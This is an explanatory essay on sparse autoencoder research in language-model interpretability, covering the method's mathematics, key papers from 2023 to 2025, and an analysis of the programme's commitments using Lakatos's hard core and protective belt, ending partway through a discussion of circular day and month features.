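# The hard core and protective belt of sparse autoencoder research in interpretability

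## Sparse autoencoders and the problem they were built for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers hope each component will have a meaning a person can state. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts inside a trained network compute its outputs. Much of that field's effort went into SAEs from 2023 to 2025. The results have been mixed, which raises the question of which of the SAE programme's assumptions a bad result counts against. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos held that a research programme has a hard core of commitments its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions they revise when predictions fail.

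### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. An activation vector is the list of numbers a network holds for one token at one point in its computation. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

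A transformer also contains feed-forward blocks, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each hidden unit in a block, called an MLP neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number. The outputs of all the neurons in a block also form an activation vector, and researchers have trained SAEs on both these vectors and those from the residual stream.

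Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active. Neurons would otherwise seem like the natural parts to study, because researchers can record all of them at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out.

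One proposed cause is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network may store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. A feature here is a variable that the network itself represents and uses, such as "this text is in Arabic script". If features lie along directions that cut across many neurons, researchers should look for those directions.

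### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e)$$

Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE. Each row of the matrix $W_e$ is the detector for one latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The learned vector $b$ removes an offset that all activation vectors share, and $b_e$ sets the threshold at which each latent switches on.

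The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_d z + b$$

The columns of $W_d$ are directions in the activation space, one per latent, and together they form the dictionary. Multiplying the latent vector by $W_d$ scales each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results. The decoder can only produce weighted sums of these directions, so the method assumes that such a sum is a good description of an activation vector.

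Training adjusts all these numbers to make the loss small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. With this term alone, the SAE could copy its input using many latents at once, and nothing would push any of them to be meaningful. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, so it favours descriptions that use few of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. A higher value gives fewer active latents and a less accurate copy. (Later designs limit the number of active latents by other means.) Researchers also have to fix the length of the dictionary directions, typically at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the directions to match.

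Nobody supplies labels at any stage. This loss also does not depend on what the network goes on to do with $x$, which matters when researchers later use the network's behaviour to check what the SAE has found.

An example small enough to do by hand has activation vectors of two numbers and a dictionary of three directions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the directions stand for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits):

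$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.6, 0.8), \quad d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$$

Suppose both biases are zero, the encoder's detectors are the same three directions, and $\lambda = 0.1$. On a token of Arabic script, the network's activation is $x = (2, 0)$. Multiplying $x$ by the three detectors gives 2, −1.2 and −1.2, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so $z = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns $2d_1 = (2, 0)$, which equals $x$, so the loss is just the penalty, $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

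Reconstruction alone would not have singled out this answer. With three directions in two dimensions, infinitely many other values of $z$ also rebuild $(2, 0)$ exactly. One is $z = (3.2, 1, 1)$, where the extra contributions cancel. The penalty selects the original answer over this one, whose penalty is 0.52. The penalty also makes training pull latents slightly below their right values, because lowering the first latent from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

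If a token carries Arabic script at strength 2 and DNA at strength 1, the activation vector is $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.4, 0.8)$. The detectors give 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48, so the DNA latent stays off. This encoder does not produce the correct description, $z = (2, 1, 0)$, even though it would have a lower loss (0.3 against 0.78). Detectors that differ from the dictionary directions can help. For example, $(1, 0.75)$ for the first latent and $(0, 1.25)$ for the second return exactly 2 and 1. But if the token carries base64 instead of DNA, the same first detector returns 0.8 instead of 2. Three directions can share two dimensions with little interference only if they seldom occur together.

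### Labelling a latent and testing the label

Training produces thousands or millions of unnamed directions. The usual first step in interpreting a latent is to collect the texts that activate it most and see what they have in common. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with output-based explanations, in which researchers compare the latent's direction with the network's output vocabulary to see which next words it makes more likely.

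Reading texts by hand does not scale, so language models now do much of the labelling. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. They recorded a latent's activations on 50,000 fragments of text, gave GPT-4 five of the twenty most activating fragments with the activation on each token, and asked it to describe the latent. GPT-3.5 then used only that description to predict the latent's activations on other fragments, half of them highly activating and half random. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five latents of one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, so a plausible label may still predict activations poorly.

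A latent's label is a hypothesis. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence, and ask for tests on near misses and counterexamples. A label can fail because the latent fires where the concept is absent (poor specificity) or doesn't fire where the concept is present (poor sensitivity). Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on average scores.

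To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers intervene. They run the network up to the layer in question, compute the latents, change one of them and let the network carry on. Setting the latent to zero is ablation; holding it at a chosen value is clamping or pinning. Because $\hat{x}$ is an imperfect copy, putting an edited reconstruction in place of $x$ would mix the effect of the edit with the damage from the copying. The cleaner edit keeps the original vector and adds only the difference:

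$$x' = x + W_d(z' - z)$$

where $z'$ is the edited list of latents.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known intervention, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers clamped a latent that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. In a subtler case, they clamped a latent that fires on errors in computer code. A high value made the model produce an error message for correct code, and a large negative value made it print the result that faulty code would have given without the bug.

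These results are hard to explain if the labels are simply wrong, but they don't show how the network works without intervention. Setting a latent to ten times its maximum creates a state that did not occur in the data, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where an edit changed the answer through a route the network had not been using. Ablating a latent at its ordinary strength stays closer to normal operation, but it can miss a feature that the network has a backup for.

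### The two papers of autumn 2023

Two groups brought sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to wide attention within weeks of each other. Both drew on an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had already trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues, based at EleutherAI, Apollo Research and elsewhere, published their paper in September. They worked mainly on the residual streams of two small public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 numbers. Their encoder and decoder shared one set of directions, as in the first version of the example above, and a training run took under an hour on a single graphics processor. They used the automated procedure to score 150 latents per layer, and did the same for individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical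 methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The latents scored clearly higher in the early layers. By layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE brought almost no improvement. The scoring may explain some of this decline, since late latents are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which the procedure ignored.

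Cunningham and colleagues' second experiment tested how latents affect the model's predictions. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where an earlier clause had named Alice and Bob. They ran it on a variant with another name in place of Bob, saved the latents, and copied them a few at a time into the run on the original sentence. They then measured how close the predictions came to those for the variant. Reaching a given closeness took fewer and smaller edits with latents than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lost this advantage, which is decent evidence that the penalty was responsible for it.

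However, the reconstructions were poor. Replacing the activation vectors at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 25 to 40. The method did even worse on MLP activations, and many latents never fired.

On 4 October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of those MLP activations in a much simpler network, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. (They call the latents "features", as much of the literature does, but keeping the two terms separate leaves open whether a given latent corresponds to anything the network represents.) After setting aside 460 latents that never or almost never fired, they asked how interpretable the rest were.

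Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged 412 sets of examples from across the whole range of activation, because polysemantic neurons can look clean in the texts that activate them most. He gave scores out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and its fit with both the activating tokens and the predicted next words. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. A single rater who was also an author is weak evidence, but the gap is very large and automated tests also favored the latents. Given a description of a latent, Claude correctly identified which next tokens the latent promotes 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

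The paper's case studies are more persuasive than its averages. One latent fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the latent is active, and 98% where it is strongly active. Ablating the latent made the network worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron was equivalent to it, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The SAE was not trained on the network's outputs, so its training objective could not have produced the match between what activates the latent and how the latent affects the network's predictions.

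Bricken and colleagues also checked whether their latents only reflected patterns in the text. They shuffled the network's weights, trained a new SAE on the shuffled network, and found latents for single tokens and others they could not interpret. They also found that a second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded latents similar to the first's. The median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

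It was less clear how much of the network these features explained. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real MLP activations, the network kept 79% of the MLP block's predictive benefit, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because a long tail of rare features might account for the remainder. It also took no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though it suggested that the match between its two transformers favoured the first view. A one-layer model is also an easier test case, because its MLP acts on the output almost linearly, so directions are more likely to be the right units there than in a deep network.

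In 2024 researchers applied the method to large models. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) described similar work on GPT-4. Disappointing results followed in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests, and made SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs did about as well even on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data.

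## Lakatos's hard core and protective belt

The disappointing results of 2025 contradicted the prediction that SAEs would beat simpler methods. That prediction rested on assumptions about the tasks, how language models store information, and how well SAEs recover it, so a bad score is not enough to tell which assumption is false.

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, built his account of science around this problem. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) looked for a position between those of Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper held that scientists should propose bold theories and reject them when observations refute them. Kuhn objected that every theory fails to fit some observation, so scientists who followed this rule strictly would have no theories left. Lakatos agreed with Kuhn about that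 but wanted to show that keeping a theory can be rational. A longer version of his account appeared in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Alan Musgrave.

### Why a failed prediction does not single out one premise

A theory seldom yields a prediction by itself. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not say where Mars will be tonight. An astronomer also needs the masses, positions and speeds of the planets, and has to assume that no unknown body is pulling on Mars and that the atmosphere bends its light by a certain amount. If $C$ stands for Newton's laws, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for the added assumptions and $O$ for the predicted observation, the reasoning is

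$$(C \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

If astronomers then observe something other than $O$, at least one of $C, A_1, \dots, A_n$ is false, but logic alone does not determine which. The point is older than Lakatos, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) connects it with the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

Lakatos added that the observation is also open to doubt. He imagined astronomers at the Jodrell Bank radio telescope tracking planets around a distant radio star and finding them in places that the best theory of gravity rules out. The astronomers work out those places from their readings using a theory of how radio waves travel. The readings show only that the two theories are inconsistent, so astronomers who treat either theory as secure will take the readings to refute the other.

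The same holds for SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues' reconstructions were poor enough to damage Pythia-70M's predictions. Anyone who expected better was assuming that the activation vectors are sums of a few feature directions, that the dictionary was large enough to hold those directions, that training had found them, and that the L1 penalty had not distorted the latents too badly. The result counts against these assumptions taken together.

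### The two heuristics

When a prediction fails, scientists have to change something, and Lakatos thought that they choose what to change by a standing policy. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions. Its negative heuristic (a rule or hint for guiding research) is that members of the programme do not blame the core for a failed prediction. They blame one of the other assumptions, which together make up the protective belt.

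Lakatos illustrated this with an invented story. A planet strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian astronomer keeps Newton's laws, proposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on the first one, and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. If the telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, and sends up a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite records no cloud, he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each proposal changes the belt but not the core. Each also predicts something nobody had looked for before, so Lakatos did not regard the astronomer as merely stubborn.

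The first step of the story resembles a real case. In the nineteenth century, careful measurements of Uranus disagreed with its predicted orbit. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws and calculated the orbit of an unknown planet that would cause the difference. LSE's *The Logic of Discovery*, a set of lecture notes, recounts that Le Verrier sent his result to the Berlin Observatory, where astronomers found Neptune the same evening, within one degree of the place he had given.

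Lakatos's rules do not allow every repair. In the textbook *What Is This Thing Called Science?*, Alan Chalmers gives the example of an astronomer who declares that Uranus's odd orbit is its natural motion. This removes the conflict but adds nothing new to test, so the rules exclude it. By this standard, Bricken and colleagues made a legitimate repair when they suggested that a long tail of rare features might account for what their SAE missed, because researchers can train a larger dictionary and look for those features.

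The positive heuristic is a plan for building and revising the belt. Members of a programme know in advance that their first models are too simple, and roughly in what order they will improve them. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed Sun. His third law requires the planet to pull on the Sun too, so he revised the model to have both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with spheres, and included the spheres' spin and the planets' pull on one another. According to Lakatos, Newton made the early changes for theoretical reasons and examined the data closely only towards the end. The step from points to spheres was so difficult mathematically that it delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade.

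This history is open to dispute. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that Newton put the manuscript in a drawer because the data disagreed with it, and took it out again after the French remeasured the Earth. If so, Newton paid more attention to refutations than Lakatos acknowledged.

SAE research followed a similar order, from toy models to a one-layer transformer and then to Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody treated the one-layer results as final. The parallel is loose because Newton's theory determined several of his steps, while starting with a small network is mostly common sense.

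A programme is progressive if each new version predicts facts that the previous one did not, and at least some of those predictions turn out to be right. It is degenerating if new versions only explain failures after the event, or if their new predictions keep failing.

### Blaming the instrument

A researcher who wants to protect a programme's core can often blame the instrument or the method of measurement. This is sometimes an excuse, but Lakatos discussed two cases in which he thought it was justified.

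In September 1694 Newton was working on a theory of the Moon's motion. He visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, and told him to reinterpret some observations that contradicted the theory. Among other things, he taught Flamsteed a better theory of how the atmosphere refracts light, and Flamsteed corrected his data. Newton made no observations himself, and Lakatos suspected that this treatment led to the bitter quarrel between the two men. The correction was still reasonable, because Newton had identified a specific fault in the measurements that others could confirm without accepting his theory of gravity. Refraction affects the light of every star and planet, so astronomers could check the refraction theory on observations that had nothing to do with the Moon.

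The second case took much longer. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed, in an anonymous paper, that all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms. If so, every atomic weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine was an exception, with a measured weight of about 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. Lakatos pointed out that the measurement contradicts Prout only if the sample is pure chlorine. Chemists believed it was pure because they had applied all the accepted purifying procedures, so they were assuming that whatever remains after those procedures is a single pure element.

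Prout's defenders attacked that premise. Jean Charles Marignac replied to Stas at once that the experiments were exact, but that imperfect methods might explain the difference. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages, but his theories of how to separate the components turned out to be false. Ernest Rutherford's school worked out only after 1910 that atoms of different weights can behave identically in every chemical reaction. Chlorine is a mixture of two such kinds, now called isotopes, with weights close to 35 and 37, which no chemical procedure could have separated.

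Prout's defenders were right that the purification was at fault, but for most of a century they were wrong about what was wrong with it. The answer came from a different line of research. A chemist in 1880 had no good way of knowing whether "the samples are impure" was a real explanation or an excuse.

Lakatos also simplifies the history. He admits in a footnote that his version is a reconstruction, and that Prout denied there were any exceptions and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36. Saying that Prout won is also generous, because atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons, and the weights of isotopes are only close to whole numbers.

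An SAE is also an instrument, and when one performs badly, the fault may lie with the SAE or with the theory of features behind it. It is harder to tell which than in Newton's case, because the theory of refraction has nothing to do with gravity, whereas the design of an SAE assumes part of what researchers want to test, namely that activation vectors are sums of a few directions. An SAE will produce a dictionary even if the vectors lack that structure, and the result may look much like that of a badly trained SAE on vectors that have it. Researchers therefore need checks that do not depend on SAEs. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a known concept from labelled examples, or build a small artificial network whose features they already know.

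### Difficulties with the distinction

Lakatos wrote that the "methodological decision of its protagonists" makes a core irrefutable. Chalmers doubts that scientists ever made such decisions, and complains that Lakatos offered no evidence of them. He takes his counterexamples from Lakatos's favourite programmes. Copernicus moved the Sun a little to one side of the centre of the planets' orbits, so it is unclear what exactly his core was. Some nineteenth-century astronomers tried to explain the motion of Mercury by slightly altering the inverse-square law of gravitation, which Lakatos had placed in Newton's core.

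Lakatos gave a second account in a footnote. He remarked that a core develops slowly, through trial and error, and did not discuss the process further. The two accounts fit together if the decision comes at the end of the trial period, but he did not explain how to tell when that period is over. Kuhn made a similar point in his reply in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume. He thought Lakatos had told scientists that they must protect some statements without telling them how to choose which ones.

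Kuhn also distrusted the word "decision" because it suggests conscious deliberation, and people can end up where a decision would have put them without making one. This suggests a reply to Chalmers, which is that a community has a hard core if its members regularly revise other things first, whether or not anyone chose that arrangement. Historians can then look for the core in what the members did, and a few astronomers who tampered with the inverse-square law do not show that Newtonians had no core. But this reply can make the claim that a community has a hard core unfalsifiable, because no change to the core can be a counterexample if everyone who makes one counts as having left the programme. The evidence therefore has to include how the other members reacted.

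According to lecture slides by Godfrey-Smith (2020), Lakatos held that a programme's hard core never changes. Lakatos did allow that a core may crumble if the programme stops predicting new facts, but then scientists abandon the programme instead of amending it. Larry Laudan's rival account from 1977 described research traditions. One difference, according to lecture slides from NYU, is that ideas can move in and out of a tradition's core.

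Prout's case somewhat favours Laudan. Chemists saved the whole-number rule by changing what they meant by a pure element, and Lakatos called this a change in the research programme itself while still counting it as Prout's success. A defender of Lakatos can say that the central claim stayed in place while one of its terms became more precise. The dispute is partly about what to call the change. If SAE researchers gave up one central commitment and kept the rest, one observer might call the result an amended programme and another a successor. It is more informative to list the commitments separately and say which ones the researchers abandoned.

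The last difficulty, which Lakatos accepted, is that the results of defending a hard core become clear only with hindsight. Newtonians defended their laws in the same way when Uranus and Mercury departed from their predicted orbits. The defence led to the discovery of Neptune in the first case, but in the second, astronomers tried for decades to explain the discrepancy, which ended up as evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, argued that if scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may carry on, the rules do not seem to rule anything out.

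Lakatos answered that his rules were for appraising programmes, not advising scientists, although he required members of a degenerating programme to admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no fuller answer in his surviving letters to Feyerabend and says the problem is still open. It also describes an embarrassing example in which Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued in 1974 that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences in scores between people and their children or grandchildren, which heredity could not explain.

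This objection weakens the verdict "degenerating" more than it weakens the distinction between core and belt. Anyone can examine researchers' present arguments and habits to see what they protect, but it may take decades to settle whether they were wise to protect it.

### Sorting the commitments of the SAE programme

No SAE paper declares a hard core, so any sorting is a reconstruction of the kind that Lakatos made for Prout. It needs explicit tests, or it will only reflect the preferences of whoever does the sorting. Three seem reasonable:

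1. The commitment is a premise in the founding papers, here the two from autumn 2023. A premise is something that the argument for the method needs, as opposed to a setting that the researchers varied.
2. The commitment survived every revision of the method.
3. Researchers would call dropping it leaving the programme.

The test of survival provides evidence of how researchers behave, which Chalmers found missing in Lakatos. But a commitment may survive only because nobody has tried to revise it, and a future revision could move it from the core to the belt. The test of leaving follows Chalmers's account of Lakatos, in which changing the core means opting out of the programme. His example is Tycho Brahe, who left the Copernican programme when he proposed that the planets orbit the Sun while the Sun orbits the Earth. Applying this test to SAEs takes judgement, because it depends on what researchers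 would say about changing the core, which most of them have not done.

A commitment belongs to the core if it passes all three tests, and to the belt if researchers have freely changed it while continuing the research programme. Any other commitment is a doubtful case.

| Commitment | Premise in the founding papers? | Survived every revision? | Would dropping it mean leaving? | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
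| Linear features: activation vectors are sums of feature directions | Yes | Yes, the standard designs all keep a decoder that adds up directions | Yes | Core |
| Superposition: networks store more features than they have dimensions | Yes | Yes | Probably | Core, with some doubt |
| Sparsity as a route to single meanings | Yes | Yes, though the means of enforcing it changed | Yes | Core |
| One correct set of features | Bricken and colleagues left it open | Unclear | Depends on the researcher | Doubtful |
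| L1 penalty | No, it was a means to sparsity | No | No | Belt |
| Dictionary size | No, researchers varied it from the start | No | No | Belt |
| Layer | No, researchers tried several | No | No | Belt |
| Usefulness: a better account of features will beat simpler methods on practical tasks | A hope more than a premise | Not part of the method | Depends on the researcher | Uncertain |

The L1 penalty, for example, clearly belongs to the protective belt, because researchers could replace it with another way of limiting the number of active latents without doubting that sparsity was the right aim.

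The phrase "linear features" covers two claims. Linear readability is the claim that projecting the activation vector onto one direction recovers the value of a feature. Additive decomposition is the further claim that the whole vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A linear probe needs only readability, while an SAE needs both. A researcher who gave up additive decomposition could still use probes, but would have little reason to train a standard SAE.

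Superposition is in the hard core because it explains why a dictionary should have more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. Its place there is open to doubt. If a network had no more features than dimensions, researchers could still want a sparse method to find the right directions, with a smaller dictionary, and some might call that the same programme. But most of the work since 2023 would lose its rationale, because it went into ever larger dictionaries.

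The idea of one correct set of features is the hardest to place in either the hard core or the protective belt. If features are the network's own variables, there is presumably a definite list of them. Bricken and colleagues' comparison of two separately trained transformers also makes most sense as a search for something both had learned. Yet they left the question open, and a researcher can train SAEs while regarding each dictionary as one useful description among several. Lakatos's remark about slow development may apply here, because the programme is only a few years old and its members may not have settled the question yet.

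The usefulness assumption fits Lakatos's scheme badly. Cunningham and colleagues hoped that their method would make models more transparent and easier to steer, but their argument that latents are interpretable does not depend on this. When Google DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority after poor practical results, it acted as though usefulness was a condition of continuing. Someone who mainly wants to know how networks work could accept the same results and carry on. Still, any prediction that SAEs will beat simpler methods at a task relies on the usefulness assumption. If that prediction fails, researchers can give up this assumption and keep the others in the table.

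## Linear features

The phrase "linear features" covers several claims, including linear readability and additive decomposition. Both of these assume that a feature's value is a single number, and explaining a whole network with an SAE also assumes that the list of features is complete. These claims can fail separately, and most of the evidence bears on only one or two of them.

### Four separate claims

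Let $x$ be the activation vector at some layer for one token, $b$ a constant offset and $S$ a set of features. The claims are:

1. Each feature is one-dimensional. Its value on any input is a single number, $c_i \in \mathbb{R}$.
2. Each feature is linearly readable. Some fixed vector $r_i$ recovers its value with little error: $c_i \approx r_i \cdot (x - b)$.
3. The activation vector decomposes additively: $x = b + \sum_{i \in S} c_i d_i + e$. Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the remainder $e$ carries no information about the features in $S$. Directions and readouts have to match, $r_i \cdot d_i = 1$, so that adding one unit of a feature to $x$ raises its readout by one.
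4. The decomposition has full coverage, meaning that $S$ contains every feature the network uses at that layer. If $F$ is the rest of the network's computation, deleting the remainder should then make no difference: $F(x - e) \approx F(x)$.

Linear probes beat SAEs on some practical tasks. These results are not evidence against the claim that features are linear, because a linear probe requires only that a feature be linearly readable from the model's activations. They may still bear on the other claims.

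Researchers have often conflated different claims about linear features. Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper on superposition called a representation linear if each feature has a direction and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions. Chris Olah, a co-author, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition confused the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In that sense, the network represents several features together by adding their representations, and a more intense feature by scaling its representation up. Olah thought this second idea was much more important. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, identifies at least three meanings of the term in the literature.

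Each claim about individual features also has a weak version, that some of a network's features are one-dimensional, readable and additive, and a strong version, that all of them are. The Arabic-script latent and the many successful probes support the weak version, but they are poor evidence for the strong one because probes and SAEs can only find features of this kind. According to Engels, Smith and Tegmark's *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that the evidence supported only the weak version.

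### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Additive decomposition can look like a consequence of the first two claims. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, devised a counterexample.

Suppose a language model sets aside fifty dimensions of its activation vectors for animals. Fifty perpendicular directions of length one, $u_1, \dots, u_{50}$, stand for attributes such as size, furriness and length of tail. Each of a thousand animals is a particular mixture of these attributes, also of length one:

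$$v_{\text{elephant}} = \sum_{j=1}^{50} a_j u_j$$

The number $a_j$ is the elephant's score on attribute $j$, and a typical score has magnitude about $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. The thousand animal directions share the fifty dimensions by superposition. When the text mentions an elephant, this part of the activation vector is $x = v_{\text{elephant}}$.

Different circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, use this vector differently. A circuit that looks up facts about elephants reads $v_{\text{elephant}} \cdot x$, which is 1 for an elephant and typically within about 0.14 of zero for other animals. Another circuit, which computes whether a person with allergies is at risk, reads the furriness direction. A third reads the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. The network represents and uses all 1,050 variables, so they all count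 as features. Each is a single number that a projection recovers.

The animal features and the attributes each rebuild the vector on their own, since $x = 1 \cdot v_{\text{elephant}}$ and $x = \sum_j a_j u_j$. A dictionary that contains all 1,050 directions, with the features' values as coefficients, therefore returns $2x$ rather than $x$.

Halving every term fixes the sum:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} v_{\text{elephant}} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{50} a_j u_j$$

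But the elephant circuit now receives only half of its input through the elephant term. The other half, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j a_j^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, arrives through the fifty attributes. Deleting the elephant latent would therefore remove only half of the circuit's input, and a diagram of the circuit would connect it to 51 latents instead of one. The diagram of the size circuit would be even more complicated, because half of that circuit's input could come through any of a thousand animals. Dropping the attributes from the dictionary makes the elephant circuit simple again but complicates the size circuit further. Dropping the animals instead simplifies the size circuit and complicates the elephant circuit.

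The example also shows a weakness in using reconstruction to test coverage. A dictionary of animals reconstructs $x$ perfectly but has no latent for size, which the network uses. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is complete, although a large one can show that something is missing.

Other researchers objected that this network has no separate elephant feature. It represents an elephant only by its attributes, so it could not distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. On this view, the attributes are the real features, an animal is just a common combination of them, and a good dictionary would contain only the attributes.

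Bushnaq accepted that the elephant direction includes the elephant's attributes, but did not think this made it less real. Some circuits respond specifically to that direction, and researchers would struggle to recognise them if they described the network only in terms of attributes, as they do when they describe it in terms of neurons. He added that the network can represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction, with some interference. It cannot freely combine many attributes this way, but random directions in fifty dimensions would have a similar limit.

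He also changed the example to meet the objection. In the new version, the animals occupy a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty in which each animal has its own random direction. The elephant direction now contains more than the elephant's attributes, but a circuit that reads the whole direction still overlaps with those attributes.

This version of the counterexample works only if some circuits read the mixture of an animal's attributes and its random part. A dictionary of the attributes and the random parts does decompose the vector additively, and if the elephant circuit reads only the random part, every feature has its own term. Circuits that read the mixture could benefit a network, because when the two parts are equally large, reading the whole direction reduces the typical interference from another animal from about 0.14 to 0.10. Bushnaq guessed that such cases are common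 in real networks, since a network's circuits don't have to share one set of directions. The example itself shows only that additivity is an extra assumption.

### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) provided more direct evidence against the claim that each feature is a single number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they looked for features that need several numbers at once. They called a group of coordinates irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. Dog breed would also be reducible if each breed had its own perpendicular direction and only one breed occurred at a time. A position on a circle is irreducible because fixing one coordinate leaves at most two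 possible values for the other.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" (Engels et al., 2024) used SAEs to search for features that cannot be broken down into independent one-dimensional features. It grouped similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the shape the points formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a measure of irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

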